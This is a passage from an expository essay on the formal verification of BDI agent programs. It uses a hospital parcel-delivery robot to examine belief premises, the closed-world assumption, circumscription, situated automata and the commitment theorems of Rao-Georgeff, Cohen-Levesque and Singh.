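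The robot therefore calls a porter if it believes that the door is shut and also if it has no belief about the door. The translation also adds an action `δ` for applying a rule, an action `e` for reaching the end of its body, and a flag `start` that is true in between. A program whose only rule is *deliver* becomes

`(δ; drive through; release; e)*`

where the star stands for any finite number of repetitions, including none.

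A proof for one delivery is now fairly mechanical. Suppose that the robot starts with

`G(parcel_in_ward) ∧ B(door_open) ∧ B(holding_parcel) ∧ ¬start`

and that the designer has described "drive through" and "release" as before. The logic writes `⟨[a]⟩Q` when a has at least one finishing run and all its finishing runs end with Q. Then:

1. The axiom for rules allows `δ`, because the robot has the goal, passes the test and hasn't started this body. Its beliefs don't change.
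2. The axiom for "drive through" adds `B(robot_in_ward)` and preserves `B(holding_parcel)`, which the action's postcondition doesn't mention.
3. The axiom for "release" adds `B(parcel_in_ward)`. A further axiom, `B(p) → ¬G(p)`, removes the goal.
4. The axiom for `e` resets the flag.

Together these give

`⟨[δ; drive through; release; e]⟩ B(parcel_in_ward)`

Alechina, Dastani, Logan and Meyer had already used the automated prover MSPASS on a small example in *A Logic of Agent Programs* (2007). An automated prover searches for a proof on its own, whereas the user normally has to guide a proof assistant.

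Claims about a whole program are harder to interpret than this one. Alechina and colleagues express a safety property of the translated program ξ as `φ → [ξ]ψ` and a liveness property, meaning that something good happens, as `φ → ⟨ξ⟩ψ`. The diamond requires only one successful run. A hospital would therefore learn from such a liveness proof only that the robot *can* come to believe that it has delivered the parcel, which is a much weaker guarantee than GOAL's `↦`.

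The safety proofs also leave out runs in which a plan stalls. If the robot reaches an action whose precondition it doesn't believe, the plan's body halts and stays among the robot's active plans. But ξ describes only runs that begin and end with no plan active, so `[ξ]ψ` doesn't cover a delivery that stalls in the corridor, much as every box formula leaves out runs that don't finish.

Whether a delivery stalls can depend on how the interpreter schedules its work, which was the paper's main subject. An interleaving interpreter may run a step of one rule's body and then a step of another's, so another rule can make the robot put the parcel down before "release", as the fire alarm did under PRS. A non-interleaving interpreter finishes one body before it starts the next. In the logic, an interleaving interpreter may apply a rule if that rule's own flag is false, while a non-interleaving interpreter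 may do so only if every flag is false. The designer can therefore see in the axioms which strategy a proof depends on.

### The assumption in SimpleAPL

The results so far concern the agent's beliefs. Alechina and colleagues connect these beliefs to the world only by assuming that "the agent's beliefs are always correct" and that actions always achieve their postconditions. This lets them specify the preconditions and results of actions through beliefs alone. They leave sensing, and actions in an external environment, to future work.

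This states the true-belief assumption explicitly, to the paper's credit, and with it the proof above does show that the parcel arrives. The assumption is weaker than it may sound, because beliefs can be correct without being complete. A robot with no belief about the door satisfies the assumption but never starts the delivery.

SimpleAPL's logic, like GOAL's, can express that the agent believes the parcel is in the ward, `B(parcel_in_ward)`, but not that the parcel is actually there, `parcel_in_ward`. The assumption that this belief is true, `B(parcel_in_ward) → parcel_in_ward`, is therefore not a formula of the logic, so a prover such as MSPASS can't use it as a premise or report which beliefs a particular proof needed to be true. The hospital has to assume that every belief is true at every moment, when it would much rather have a short list of beliefs to check.

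### Goal Decomposition Trees

*Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees* (Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini, 2008) starts from the environment instead. The designer draws a tree whose root is the agent's main goal and whose leaves are actions. Each node has a satisfaction condition, a formula that should be true when the agent finishes the node. An operator on each inner node determines how the agent uses that node's children. With `SeqAnd`, the agent carries out two children in order, and both must succeed. With `SeqOr`, it tries the second only if the first fails. With `Iter`, it repeats a single child until the parent's condition is true.

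The tree then yields a list of proof obligations, which are formulas to prove, written in essentially the same logic that describes the environment. If they all hold, the agent achieves the conditions it is supposed to achieve. Each obligation concerns one node and its children, so a designer can change part of a tree without redoing the whole proof.

Mermet and colleagues object that GOAL's proof system can't verify `↦`. This seems inconsistent with the GOAL paper, which derives `↦` from `ensures` and uses it for the shopping agent. Their complaint that GOAL's fairness assumption is difficult to implement seems more reasonable.

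This method has no belief operator. Instead, it separates the agent from the world by dividing the variables into two kinds. Environment variables can change for any reason, at any time except during one of the agent's actions. Only the agent's own actions change its internal variables. When the agent evaluates a condition on an environment variable it has access to, it gets the variable's actual current value, rather like the 1985 agent that sensed everything. If the designer wants the agent to rely on an estimate, the estimate needs a separate internal variable.

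Actions may fail, so each has a "guaranteed property on failure" as well as a precondition and a postcondition for success. In one of the paper's examples, a robot tries to open a closed door. The door is open if the attempt succeeds and locked if it fails. A failed attempt therefore gives the robot some information that the proof can use.

The obligation for a `SeqAnd` node refers to three moments: when the agent starts the first child, when it starts the second, and when it finishes. The environment may change between the two children, so the method keeps only the part of the first child's result that concerns internal variables, an operation called projection.

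Mermet and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to meet another agent. It first locates the other agent, which gives

`around ∧ pos_est = pos_t`

Here `around` records that the other agent is near, `pos_est` is the estimated position and `pos_t` the real one. Then it walks to the estimated position. Projection keeps `around` and drops `pos_est = pos_t`, because the other agent may have wandered off in the meantime. The designer can still prove

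`around → pos = pos_est`

which means that the agent ends up where it thought the other one was. Had the designer asked for `pos = pos_t`, the proof would have failed, and rightly so.

The same problem arises in the hospital delivery example. Suppose a `SeqAnd` node has two children, "open the door" and "drive through", and "drive through" has the precondition `door_open`. The designer must prove that each leaf's precondition is true when the agent reaches that leaf. But the door is an environment variable, and projection removes `door_open` as soon as the first child is done. The designer therefore can't prove the precondition of "drive through", since somebody might shut the door.

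The designer can use a synchronised version of `SeqAnd`, which locks chosen variables between the two children, but the hospital then has to make sure that nobody touches the door. Alternatively, the designer can drop the precondition and treat a shut door as one way "drive through" can fail, with "the robot is still in the corridor" as its guaranteed property on failure. One can then prove a weak guarantee about where the robot is, namely that it ends up in either the ward or the corridor.

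Letting the robot keep trying at a shut door, using `Iter`, should not make a proof possible, because nothing in the model guarantees that anybody will ever open the door. The obligations for `Iter` require a variant, an internal quantity that decreases with every attempt, successful or not, and can't go below some lowest value. For a robot crossing a grid towards a fixed target, the remaining distance works if every move succeeds, but a robot in front of a shut door makes no such progress. A counter of remaining attempts would decrease, but the parent's condition must also be true when the variant reaches its lowest value, and the door may still be shut then.

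Some conclusions reached this way are about the world itself. In another of the paper's examples, an agent pushes a heavy load that is less than 45 units from its target, and one push covers more than that distance. The obligation ends in `pos' = pos_t`, where `pos'` is the load's position afterwards. This conclusion describes an external object and doesn't involve the agent's beliefs.

These proofs depend on assumptions about the environment. Nothing in it may interfere with an action in progress, so nobody can shut the door while the robot is halfway through. Every invariant that the designer has written for the environment must also hold at all times. Mermet and colleagues use such invariants to model perception. For an agent that sees only in black and white, they add a variable for the perceived colour and an invariant that makes it "black" when the object's real colour is dark enough.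 An invariant could link a pressure gauge's reading to the pressure in a tank in the same way. If the gauge jams, as the shuttle's did in Georgeff and Ingrand's test, the invariant no longer holds, and any proof that relied on it no longer applies.

The three systems compare as follows.

| | GOAL | SimpleAPL | Goal Decomposition Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Consistent, with no stated link to the world | Always correct, but possibly incomplete | No belief operator; the agent reads the environment variables it has access to, and estimates are internal variables |
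| Actions | Update beliefs as the designer's triples describe; a disabled action changes nothing | Always achieve their postconditions | May fail, with a guaranteed property on failure; always finish |
| Outside change | None in the model | None in the model; sensing is future work | Any environment variable may change between actions, but not during one unless the action changes it |
| What one can prove | The agent comes to believe that it has achieved its goal | What the agent believes and wants after a run; facts about the world only through the assumption on beliefs | The satisfaction conditions of the goals, including conditions on the environment |

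## Where does the proof break when beliefs are missing, false or out of date?

The verification rule requires a proof of

`pre ∧ app → [body]goal`

Since the interpreter tests only whether the agent believes `app`, the hospital needs, in GOAL's notation,

`pre ∧ B(app) → [body]goal`

For *deliver*, this means getting from `B(door_open)` to `door_open`, which takes several premises that the shared language kept out of sight.

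### Four premises

Some time passes between the robot's test and the moment it starts to drive through the door. Write `wait` for everything that happens in between, including whatever other people and the robot's other procedures do. The claim to prove is then

`holding_parcel ∧ B(door_open) → [wait][drive through; release]parcel_in_ward`

Three premises are enough:

- True belief: `B(door_open) → door_open`
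- Persistence: `holding_parcel ∧ door_open → [wait](holding_parcel ∧ door_open)`
- Adequate action model: `holding_parcel ∧ door_open → [drive through; release]parcel_in_ward`

If the robot's belief is true, `door_open` holds at the moment of the test. Persistence means that this fact and the one about the parcel remain true until the robot starts to move. The action model is a general truth, so it still applies after the wait, and it implies that the parcel is then delivered. If any of these three assumptions is missing, the conclusion no longer follows.

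All three can be true of a robot that never believes the door is open and so never delivers anything. A guarantee that the robot tries *deliver* at all needs another premise:

- Noticing: `door_open → B(door_open)`

Even this guarantees only that *deliver* passes its test. The interpreter may still select another procedure for the same goal, and termination always needs a separate proof.

The robot needs to notice and have true beliefs about only the door, and only when it makes its test. This is a much weaker requirement than SimpleAPL's blanket assumption.

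Which premise fails depends on whether the belief is missing, false or out of date. If the door is open and the robot has no belief about it, noticing fails. If the robot wrongly believes that the door is open, true belief fails. If a belief goes out of date, the premise that fails depends on whether the change comes before or after the robot tests the belief. Suppose the robot sees the open door at 9:00, tests its belief at 9:10 and reaches the doorway at 9:15. If a nurse shuts the door at 9:05, the belief is already false when the robot tests it, so true belief fails. If she shuts it at 9:12, the belief was true when the robot tested it, so persistence fails instead.

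The two cases also need different remedies. Looking at the door just before the test would fix the 9:05 case but not the 9:12 case. In the 9:12 case, the robot would have to test again at the doorway. This shortens the time between testing and crossing, but somebody could still shut the door while the robot is crossing.

### Six cases

The door is either open or shut. The robot believes it is open, believes it is shut, or has no belief either way. To isolate the effect of the robot's beliefs, assume that the parcel is in the gripper, nobody moves the door, the actions work as described, and *deliver* is the only procedure for the goal.

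| The robot's belief | Door open | Door shut |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it is open | Success | Failed execution |
| Believes it is shut | Harmless omission | Harmless omission |
| No belief | Harmless omission | Harmless omission |

Only one of the six cases contradicts the claim we wanted to prove. The robot believes the door is open when it is shut, drives at it, and perhaps releases the parcel in the corridor. This is also the only case in which the true-belief condition fails. Whether a proof reveals the problem depends on the environment model. If driving at a shut door never finishes in the model, the box formula is true in this case too.

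The robot may not notice the failure either. If it records the expected effects of its actions, as it does under de Silva and colleagues' rules, it will treat the goal as achieved and never try again.

The four omissions are harmless in the sense that the robot takes no wrong action. When the door is shut, staying put is the right decision, even if the robot knows nothing about the door. When the door is open, the robot misses a delivery it could have made, and noticing fails in these two cases. A missed delivery could harm a patient if the parcel contains blood for a transfusion, but a partial-correctness proof does not rule it out.

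In a shared language, only two of the table's six cases can arise, because the language cannot describe a robot whose belief is missing or differs from the facts. If `door_open` is true, the test and the delivery both succeed, and if it is false, the robot stays where it is.

### When no belief counts as "no"

In the table, a robot without a belief about the door always stays put. This changes if the applicability condition contains a negation. Suppose the designer adds `not blocked(corridor)` so that the robot won't set off down a corridor full of beds.

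Alechina (2012), in *Reasoning about Plan Revision in Agent Programs*, describes a simplified agent language in which the belief base is a set of positive facts, read under the closed-world assumption. The test for a clear corridor therefore establishes only

`¬B(blocked(corridor))`

The proof needs `¬blocked(corridor)`. The premise that would connect the two is

`¬B(blocked(corridor)) → ¬blocked(corridor)`

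which is equivalent to

`blocked(corridor) → B(blocked(corridor))`

This is the noticing premise, applied to blockages. When the robot tested for an open door, the worst result of failing to notice one was a missed delivery. With the negated test, a robot that fails to notice a blockage drives into the beds. True belief is now the less urgent premise, because a robot that wrongly believes the corridor is blocked just stays where it is.

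A robot that has just started up may have nothing about the corridor in its belief base. If it could distinguish "unknown" from "false", it would wait or go and look. Under the closed-world assumption, it takes the corridor to be clear and sets off. If there are beds in the way, the missing belief leads to a failed execution. If the corridor is clear, the robot makes its delivery without having to check first, which is a real benefit because a robot that had to confirm the absence of every possible obstacle would hardly ever move.

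The closed-world assumption suited databases. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) contrasts it with the open-world assumption, under which the only answers to a query are those that one can prove from the stored facts. Treating a missing fact as false is reasonable if somebody keeps the list complete. A hospital pharmacy can treat a drug that isn't on its stock list as out of stock because the staff record everything that comes in, but nobody keeps such a list of beds left in corridors.

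"Either... or" statements cause a different problem. Suppose a porter reports that either the east or the west corridor is blocked, without saying which. The robot can't prove that the east corridor is blocked, so it assumes that corridor is clear, and it does the same for the west corridor. Together these assumptions contradict the report. Reiter showed that such contradictions can't arise in a database of Horn clauses, which are, roughly, facts and rules with a single conclusion. Alechina's sets of facts avoid these contradictions for this reason, but they also can't store the porter's report.

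Alechina also makes SimpleAPL's assumption that beliefs are always correct. Under the closed-world assumption, this has two readings. If it covers only the stored facts, an empty belief base satisfies it, and the robot can still drive into the beds. If it also covers everything the robot treats as false, every fact missing from the belief base must be false in the world, so the robot would have complete knowledge of everything its vocabulary can express. A proof that the parcel arrives needs this stronger reading, at least for the corridor.

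### The qualification problem

The condition `not blocked(corridor)` covers only one of many possible obstacles. In *Circumscription*, the computer scientist John McCarthy called the general difficulty the qualification problem. A complete statement of the conditions under which an action succeeds would need an impractical and implausible number of qualifications. To cross a river in a rowboat, for example, one needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other. Even if one adds so many conditions that the rule is almost impossible to apply, somebody will still think of another.

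For *deliver*, this is a problem with the action model:

`holding_parcel ∧ door_open → [drive through; release]parcel_in_ward`

This is false as a general statement about hospitals. The floor may be wet, the battery may run out, the gripper may stick, or a child may take the parcel. The robot's beliefs about the door and the parcel can all remain true while any of these things happens.

The designer could add each obstacle to the precondition as it comes to mind, but then the robot or its caller has to make sure that each new condition is true. If the robot tests for a dry floor, it needs a belief about the floor, and it will skip deliveries whenever it lacks one. If the caller guarantees a dry floor, the hospital has one more condition to ensure. Each addition makes the formula more accurate but the procedure harder to use. The designer also can't add obstacles that nobody has thought of,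 so they will be missing from both the proof and the belief base.

*Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of the same paper, describes someone who won't accept the unstated limits of a river-crossing puzzle. He proposes a bridge, since nothing in the text rules one out, then a helicopter, then a winged horse. When he hears the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add to the puzzle that nothing can go wrong with the boat. He wanted a form of reasoning that reaches that conclusion from common sense.

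His proposal, circumscription, starts from the rule that a boat will get you across unless something prevents it. One then conjectures that the only things that prevent it are those that the known facts force one to accept. In symbols, let A(P) be the known facts about some property P. Circumscription adds, for any property Φ that one cares to substitute,

`A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))`

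If Φ fits the same facts as P, and P applies to everything Φ applies to, then Φ and P apply to exactly the same things. In effect, P applies to as few things as the facts allow.

Let P(x) mean that x prevents the robot's delivery, and suppose that the known facts don't require any obstacle. Take Φ to be a property that nothing has. Φ fits the facts, so the first condition is true, and the second is trivially true. It follows that nothing prevents the delivery. The porter's message is not a problem here either. In a case of the same form, where A or B is a block, McCarthy derives that either A is the only block or B is. The robot would likewise conclude that exactly one of the two corridors is blocked, which is a sensible reading of the message.

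With circumscription, adding a fact can remove a conclusion. If the robot learns that there is a bed in the doorway, it can no longer derive that nothing prevents the delivery. In ordinary logic, a proof from some premises is still a proof when one adds more. A theorem about *deliver* that depends on circumscription could therefore fail later because of a fact nobody knows now. McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is correct only if one has taken all the relevant facts into account. He describes circumscription as a rule of conjecture in life, although it is a rule of inference in puzzles.

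He also admits that, taken literally, the underlying rule seems to state only that one can use a tool unless one can't. He defends it as useful advice, since it suggests making a plan that uses the tool. That seems right for a robot deciding what to do, but a hospital that wants a guarantee has to take the rule literally, and can then prove only that the parcel will arrive unless something prevents it.

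### Is the shared language to blame?

These failures come from leaving out the belief operator `B`, and the decision to write facts and tests in one language is only partly to blame. The premise `B(door_open) → door_open` also uses a shared vocabulary, since `door_open` has to mean the same thing on both sides. A shared vocabulary causes no problems if the logic has both formulas marked as beliefs and unmarked formulas about the world. GOAL has only the marked kind.

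A formal system can also represent beliefs without a belief operator. In *Multilanguage hierarchical logics*, Giunchiglia and Serafini (1994) proposed systems with several distinct languages as an alternative to modal logics, which use operators such as `B`. They proved that the theorems of the most common modal logics carry over to these systems. In *Agents as Reasoners, Observers or Believers* (1995), they modelled each agent's beliefs as a separate logical theory and explicitly described the relations between the theories. A bridge rule lets us draw a conclusion in one theory from a statement in another.

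Our example would have one theory for the hospital and one for the robot's beliefs. With `⇒` for "lets us infer", the two bridge rules for the door are

`robot: door_open ⇒ hospital: door_open`

`hospital: door_open ⇒ robot: door_open`

The rule from robot to hospital plays the part of true belief, and the rule from hospital to robot plays the part of noticing. Without them, nothing about the hospital follows from the robot's theory, even though both theories spell `door_open` the same way. The vocabularies don't need to match either. If the robot only stores the colour of a light above the door, the designer can write

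`robot: light_green ⇒ hospital: door_open`

Giunchiglia and Serafini could also model agents that don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. For example, a robot may have stored that door 7 is the ward door and that door 7 is open, but not combined the two beliefs. It then fails to notice that the ward door is open, even though its camera worked correctly.

Neither notation guarantees that its premises are true. A designer who writes the rule from robot to hospital without checking it makes the same assumption as one who uses a shared language, but the written rule lets other people see the assumption and question it. Neither notation helps with wet floors, because the action model is not about beliefs.

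### What the designer can prove about a belief

The classical rules have a good defence, because the designer writes the proof and may know things that the robot doesn't. If the designer can *prove* that the door is open whenever the robot believes it is, then it is harmless to write `door_open` for both the belief and the fact.

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed situated automata theory, which analyses a machine's knowledge as a relation between its state and the state of its environment over time (Rosenschein, 1985, *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*). On the usual view, a machine knows a fact if it has stored a sentence for it or can derive one from sentences it has stored. In situated automata theory, the analyst uses logic to describe what the machine knows, and the machine need not store any sentences.

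Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, give the definition. A variable x in the machine carries the information that p, written `K(x, p)`, if p is true in every possible state of the world in which x has its present value. It follows at once that

`K(x, p) → p`

because the present state is one of those states. What the machine knows in this sense is therefore always true. As the two had pointed out in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (1986), this kind of knowledge satisfies the laws of the modal logic S5, and the machine doesn't need to store any formulas. In S5, whatever one knows is true, and one also knows what one knows and what one doesn't.

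Beliefs are true by definition here, so the designer has to show that a given value carries the information, and a single possible exception means that it doesn't. If there is any possible state in which the robot's "door open" bit is on and the door is shut, the bit doesn't carry `door_open`, even when the door is open.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling's report describes a way to build machines whose states carry what the designer wants. The designer decides what each input and each stored value is to mean, and describes how the world changes from one moment to the next. Write:

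- `M_in(u)` for what the input u means
- `M(v)` for what the stored value v means
- `S(φ)` for what must be true one moment after φ is true
- `R(φ)` for the stored value that represents φ

Representing a fact may lose information but must never add any, so φ has to imply `M(R(φ))`. The machine starts with the value that represents what is true at the beginning. At each moment it replaces its stored value v with

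`R(S(M_in(u) ∧ M(v)))`

That is, it combines what the input and the old value mean, works out what must be true a moment later, and stores that.

The theorem is that if the inputs are always true, the stored value is always true. The proof is by induction on time. The initial value is true because it represents something true. Suppose the stored value is true at some moment. The input is also true, so what `S` derives from the two together must be true a moment later. Representing it adds nothing false, so the new stored value is true too.

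Suppose a motor keeps the ward door open for at least ten seconds each time it opens, and the door sends a signal as it opens. The robot has a counter. A positive value n means that the door will stay open for at least n more seconds, and zero gives no information. The counter starts at zero. One second after a signal it is set to nine, and then it drops by one every second until it reaches zero or another signal arrives. The counter is always correct. It is correct at the start because zero is correct whatever the door is doing. It is correct a second after a signal because at least nine seconds remain. And it stays correct as it counts down because if the door will stay open for at least n more seconds now, it will stay open for at least n − 1 more a second later.

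If the robot needs four seconds from making its test to clearing the doorway, the designer can let it start only when the counter is at least four. This rule guarantees true belief and, for the door, persistence, so neither has to be assumed of the robot's beliefs any more. It does not guarantee noticing, because the door may well stay open for a minute, and for most of that time the counter will be at zero and the robot will wait.

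Rosenschein and Kaelbling's report describes a prototype compiler called RULER. It takes a description of the environment and of the conditions to track, and produces a circuit that updates the machine's state in a bounded time. Each stored value has a "valid bit". If the compiler can't prove anything about a value's initial meaning, it sets the bit to zero, which means the value carries no information about the world. This is the opposite of the closed-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as false. The group ran RULER on several small examples that involved tracking objects and combining information about them.

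The theory also explains `holding_parcel`, which the robot never tests. According to Rosenschein and Kaelbling, the more constrained the rest of the system is, the more the designer can infer about the world from a given state. If the loading bay sends the goal only after loading a parcel, and nothing can remove the parcel on the way, then the designer can infer from the presence of the goal that the robot is holding the parcel, although the robot itself does not know this.

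The same dependence is a weakness. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, found that the properties of this external notion of knowledge depend crucially, and in subtle ways, on the assumptions one makes about the system. The proof for the counter assumes that the signal is always true and that the motor keeps the door open for ten seconds. If somebody can force the door shut, the description of the environment is wrong and the proof no longer applies. The qualification problem therefore returns in the description of how doors behave.

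Still, a designer who expects a sensor to fail can include the failure in the description. Take the shuttle's pressure sensor, which jammed at a low reading. If jamming is possible, a low reading means only that the pressure is low or the sensor has jammed. Suppose that there are two sensors on the tank and the designer is willing to assume that they never jam at the same time. If both give a low reading, we have

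`(low ∨ jammed₁) ∧ (low ∨ jammed₂) ∧ ¬(jammed₁ ∧ jammed₂)`

(The sign ∨ means "or".) It follows that `low` is true. The designer no longer has to assume that each sensor is reliable, only that they don't fail together, which is a weaker assumption and probably easier to defend.

For a BDI agent, the designer would have to do this for every belief that an applicability condition tests. Entries from a well-understood sensor are good candidates. An entry from a nurse's message carries `door_open` only if nurses are never wrong and the message is fresh. If the interpreter adds an entry because an action *should* have had that effect, the entry can't be more reliable than the action model.

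## Does commitment to a goal make its achievement provable?

The proofs so far cover a single delivery attempt. But a BDI agent also has intentions, which can keep it trying after an attempt fails. A robot that finds the ward door shut can come back later or ask a nurse to open it. Persistence might seem to make up for incomplete knowledge, since an agent that keeps trying may eventually succeed despite what it didn't know at the start. Around 1990, two pairs of researchers proved theorems of roughly this kind.

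### Branching futures

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, represent time as a tree with a single past and many possible futures. The tree forks where the robot can choose between driving on and waiting. It also forks where an action may succeed or fail, and there the environment settles which branch the robot ends up on. With ◇ for "eventually", two kinds of formula matter here:

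- `inevitable ◇p`: on every branch, p is true sooner or later.
- `optional ◇p`: on at least one branch, p is true sooner or later.

An agent that lacks knowledge considers several trees possible, and it believes whatever is true in all of them. If the robot doesn't know whether the door is open, some of its trees start with the door open and others with it shut. Intentions work similarly, and `I(p)` means that the agent intends p. Rao and Georgeff require an agent to intend only its goals, and to have only goals it believes it can achieve. A robot that intends to deliver the parcel therefore believes that at least one branch leads to a delivery.

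Under another axiom, if the agent intends to do a basic action now, it does it. "Does" includes failed attempts, so the axiom guarantees only that the agent tries.

### Three kinds of commitment

A commitment strategy lays down when an agent may drop an intention. A *blindly committed* agent keeps its intention until it believes that it has succeeded:

`I(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable (I(inevitable ◇p) U B(p))`

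Here `U` means "until", in a weak sense that also allows the agent to keep its intention forever. The other two strategies replace `B(p)` at the end of the formula with something easier to satisfy:

- *Single-minded*: `B(p) ∨ ¬B(optional ◇p)`. The agent may also give up when it no longer believes that success is possible.
- *Open-minded*: `B(p) ∨ ¬G(optional ◇p)`. The agent may also give up when success is no longer among its goals, for example because the ward has cancelled the order.

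If the door sensor sticks at "shut", a single-minded robot may conclude that it can't get in and abandon the delivery. An open-minded robot may do the same, because an agent can't have a goal that it believes is impossible. A blindly committed robot keeps its intention to deliver.

None of this yet implies that anything gets delivered, since a robot could keep its intention forever. Rao and Georgeff exclude this with an axiom they call "no infinite deferral":

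`I(q) → inevitable ◇¬I(q)`

Whatever the agent intends, it will stop intending at some point on every branch. The theorem for blind commitment follows at once. The agent has to drop its intention eventually, and it can't do so before it believes p, so

`I(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable ◇B(p)`

The theorems for the other two strategies have the same conclusion, but each needs an extra premise to exclude the other reason for giving up. For a single-minded agent, the premise is `inevitable (B(optional ◇p) U B(p))`, meaning that the agent keeps believing that success is possible until it believes that it has succeeded. For an open-minded agent, the premise is that success remains a goal until the agent believes that it has succeeded.

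The axiom against infinite deferral is too strong. In this logic an agent intends every logical truth, so the robot always intends that the parcel is either in the ward or not in the ward. The axiom would require it to drop that intention, which it can't do, so the axioms contradict one another. Rao and Georgeff mention that one could restrict the axiom to formulas about actions, but they are addressing a different problem, goals of keeping something true. Exempting logical truths is enough to remove this contradiction, and the theorem about the parcel doesn't need the axiom to cover them.

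### The faulty arrival sensor

Under all three theorems, the agent will eventually *believe* it has achieved its goal. Suppose the robot recognises the ward by a magnetic strip on the threshold, but its sensor also reacts to a metal bed in the corridor. When the robot passes the bed, it concludes that it is in the ward, releases the parcel and records the delivery. It then drops its intention to deliver the parcel, even though the parcel is on the corridor floor.

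This robot may have been blindly committed throughout. It kept its intention until it believed that it had succeeded, and the theorem correctly predicted that it would come to believe this. A more stubborn strategy wouldn't have helped, because all three strategies allow the agent to stop once `B(p)` holds. A GOAL agent would have stopped too, since it can't have a goal that it believes it has achieved.

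To get from belief to achievement, Rao and Georgeff add the axiom of true beliefs, `B(p) → p`, and call an agent that satisfies it *competent*. For competent agents, the conclusion of all three theorems becomes

`inevitable ◇p`

and the parcel really does arrive. The axiom is the same premise that the procedure proofs needed, applied to a different belief. *Deliver* needed the robot to be right about the door before it set off, whereas a committed robot needs to be right about the parcel when it stops.

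Rao and Georgeff admit that real agents will often find this axiom difficult to live up to, because in its full form it also covers beliefs about the future. They point out that one can restrict it to beliefs about the present. For our delivery, a single instance is enough:

`B(parcel_in_ward) → parcel_in_ward`

A reliable arrival sensor and a blindly committed robot can't ensure on their own that every hospital parcel arrives, because a problem with the door, the gripper or the floor could still stop a delivery. Since this result seems to give the hospital a proof that every parcel arrives, the proof must rely heavily on some other premise.

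### Why the theorem seems too good

That premise is the axiom against infinite deferral, which requires the robot to drop its intention eventually. Suppose the arrival sensor is perfect, but on one branch of the future nobody ever opens the ward door. The robot's beliefs are true, so on that branch it never believes it has delivered the parcel. Because it is blindly committed, it then never drops its intention, which violates the axiom. No robot in such a hospital can meet all these conditions, so the theorem is true there but doesn't apply to any robot.

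To use the theorem, a designer must show that the robot will eventually stop intending the delivery. If the robot is blindly committed, this means showing that it will come to believe the parcel is in the ward, which is what the theorem was supposed to establish.

Rao and Georgeff noticed part of the difficulty. They point out that their theorems never use the axiom connecting intention to action, so the theorems hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They also concede that the extra premises for single-minded and open-minded agents must be true in the real world, where the agent can't enforce them.

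Rao and Georgeff then prove a theorem about a single-minded agent that carries out an intended action at every moment. The agent must also preserve its beliefs: if it believes something will hold after an action, it still believes this once it has done the action. They consider this assumption reasonable "in a world free of surprises". Such an agent eventually believes it has achieved its goal, and if it is also competent, it does achieve the goal.

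This adds action to the premises, but the proof uses it only to show that the agent continues to believe success is possible. The rest of the proof relies on the earlier theorem, and so on the same axiom. A robot would satisfy the new conditions if it kept driving round the corridor, intended every lap, and still believed after each one that it could deliver the parcel. Only the assumption that no intention lasts forever rules out its circling forever.

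### Cohen and Levesque's theorem

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, also describe an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it may drop its goals. In their logic each possible world is a single course of events, without branches. The central notion is a *persistent goal*. An agent has p as a persistent goal if

- it wants p to be true later,
- it believes that p is false now, and
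- it won't drop the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

In their longer paper of the same year, *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque proved a theorem called "From persistence to eventualities". As Creel, Menzel and Ioerger summarise it in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007), p will eventually be true if an agent has p as a persistent goal, is competent about p (meaning that p is true whenever the agent believes it), and doesn't come to believe p impossible before dropping the goal.

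The theory assumes that no agent persists forever, so the agent drops its goal at some point. It may do so only if it believes that p is true or that p is impossible. The theorem's conditions exclude the belief that p is impossible, so the agent believes p, and because the agent is competent, p is true. Rao and Georgeff's argument is nearly the same, and they say that a "fanatically committed" agent in Cohen and Levesque's sense corresponds to a competent single-minded agent in theirs.

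The robot with the faulty arrival sensor had a persistent goal and dropped it for a permitted reason. It was not competent about `parcel_in_ward`, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Creel's 2005 thesis, also called *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, notes that Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for designing artificial agents. A programmer can implement the rule for dropping goals, but competence is harder to implement because it depends on what is in the corridor as well as the program.

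### Singh's objection

In *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, Munindar Singh argues that these theorems let agents succeed too easily, writing that "fanaticism is no cure for incompetence." Cohen and Levesque's theorem requires the agent to recognise the condition it wants, but not to know how to bring it about. Singh, who also wrote *Formal Methods in DAI* with Rao and Georgeff, considers their result equally unsatisfactory.

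The problem appears if the delivery robot has the persistent goal that the hospital has a new wing. If the robot can tell without error whether the wing exists, and never comes to believe that it won't, then according to the theorem the hospital will get the wing, even if the robot stays at its charging station the whole time.

A real robot of this kind would keep its goal forever, breaking the assumption that no agent persists forever. This supports Singh's point that the proof gets its strength from that assumption. He calls the reasoning backwards because, although an agent may well drop its intentions eventually, that change can't force anything to happen outside the agent.

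Singh's alternative is to prove success from *know-how*. Roughly, an agent knows how to achieve p if it has a suitable tree of actions. The tree begins with an action the agent can perform. After each possible outcome, either p is true and the agent knows it, or the agent has another such tree to follow. The tree must end after finitely many steps.

An agent that knows how to achieve its goal must also use that know-how. In Singh's example, someone who intends to swim across a river won't necessarily get across if he walks away from the bank, or if the only way he knows how to cross is by a bridge. Singh therefore adds the constraint that when an agent's strategy selects one or more actions, the agent performs one of them. This also rules out the case of Buridan's donkey, which starved between two equally good bales of hay because it couldn't choose.

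The success theorem then states that an agent achieves p if it has a strategy for p, knows how to follow it, and acts as the constraint requires. Each action takes the agent one level further down a finite tree, so it reaches the end. If agents drop an intention when they achieve it, the theorem implies that an agent with the right know-how will eventually drop its intention, so Singh doesn't have to assume that intentions end.

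This gives more sensible results for both robots. The robot at its charging station doesn't know how to build a new wing. The robot with the faulty sensor doesn't know how to deliver parcels, because it can't tell whether it has reached the ward. If the ward door may stay shut forever, even a robot with perfect sensors doesn't know how to deliver them, unless it has another way of getting the parcel inside.

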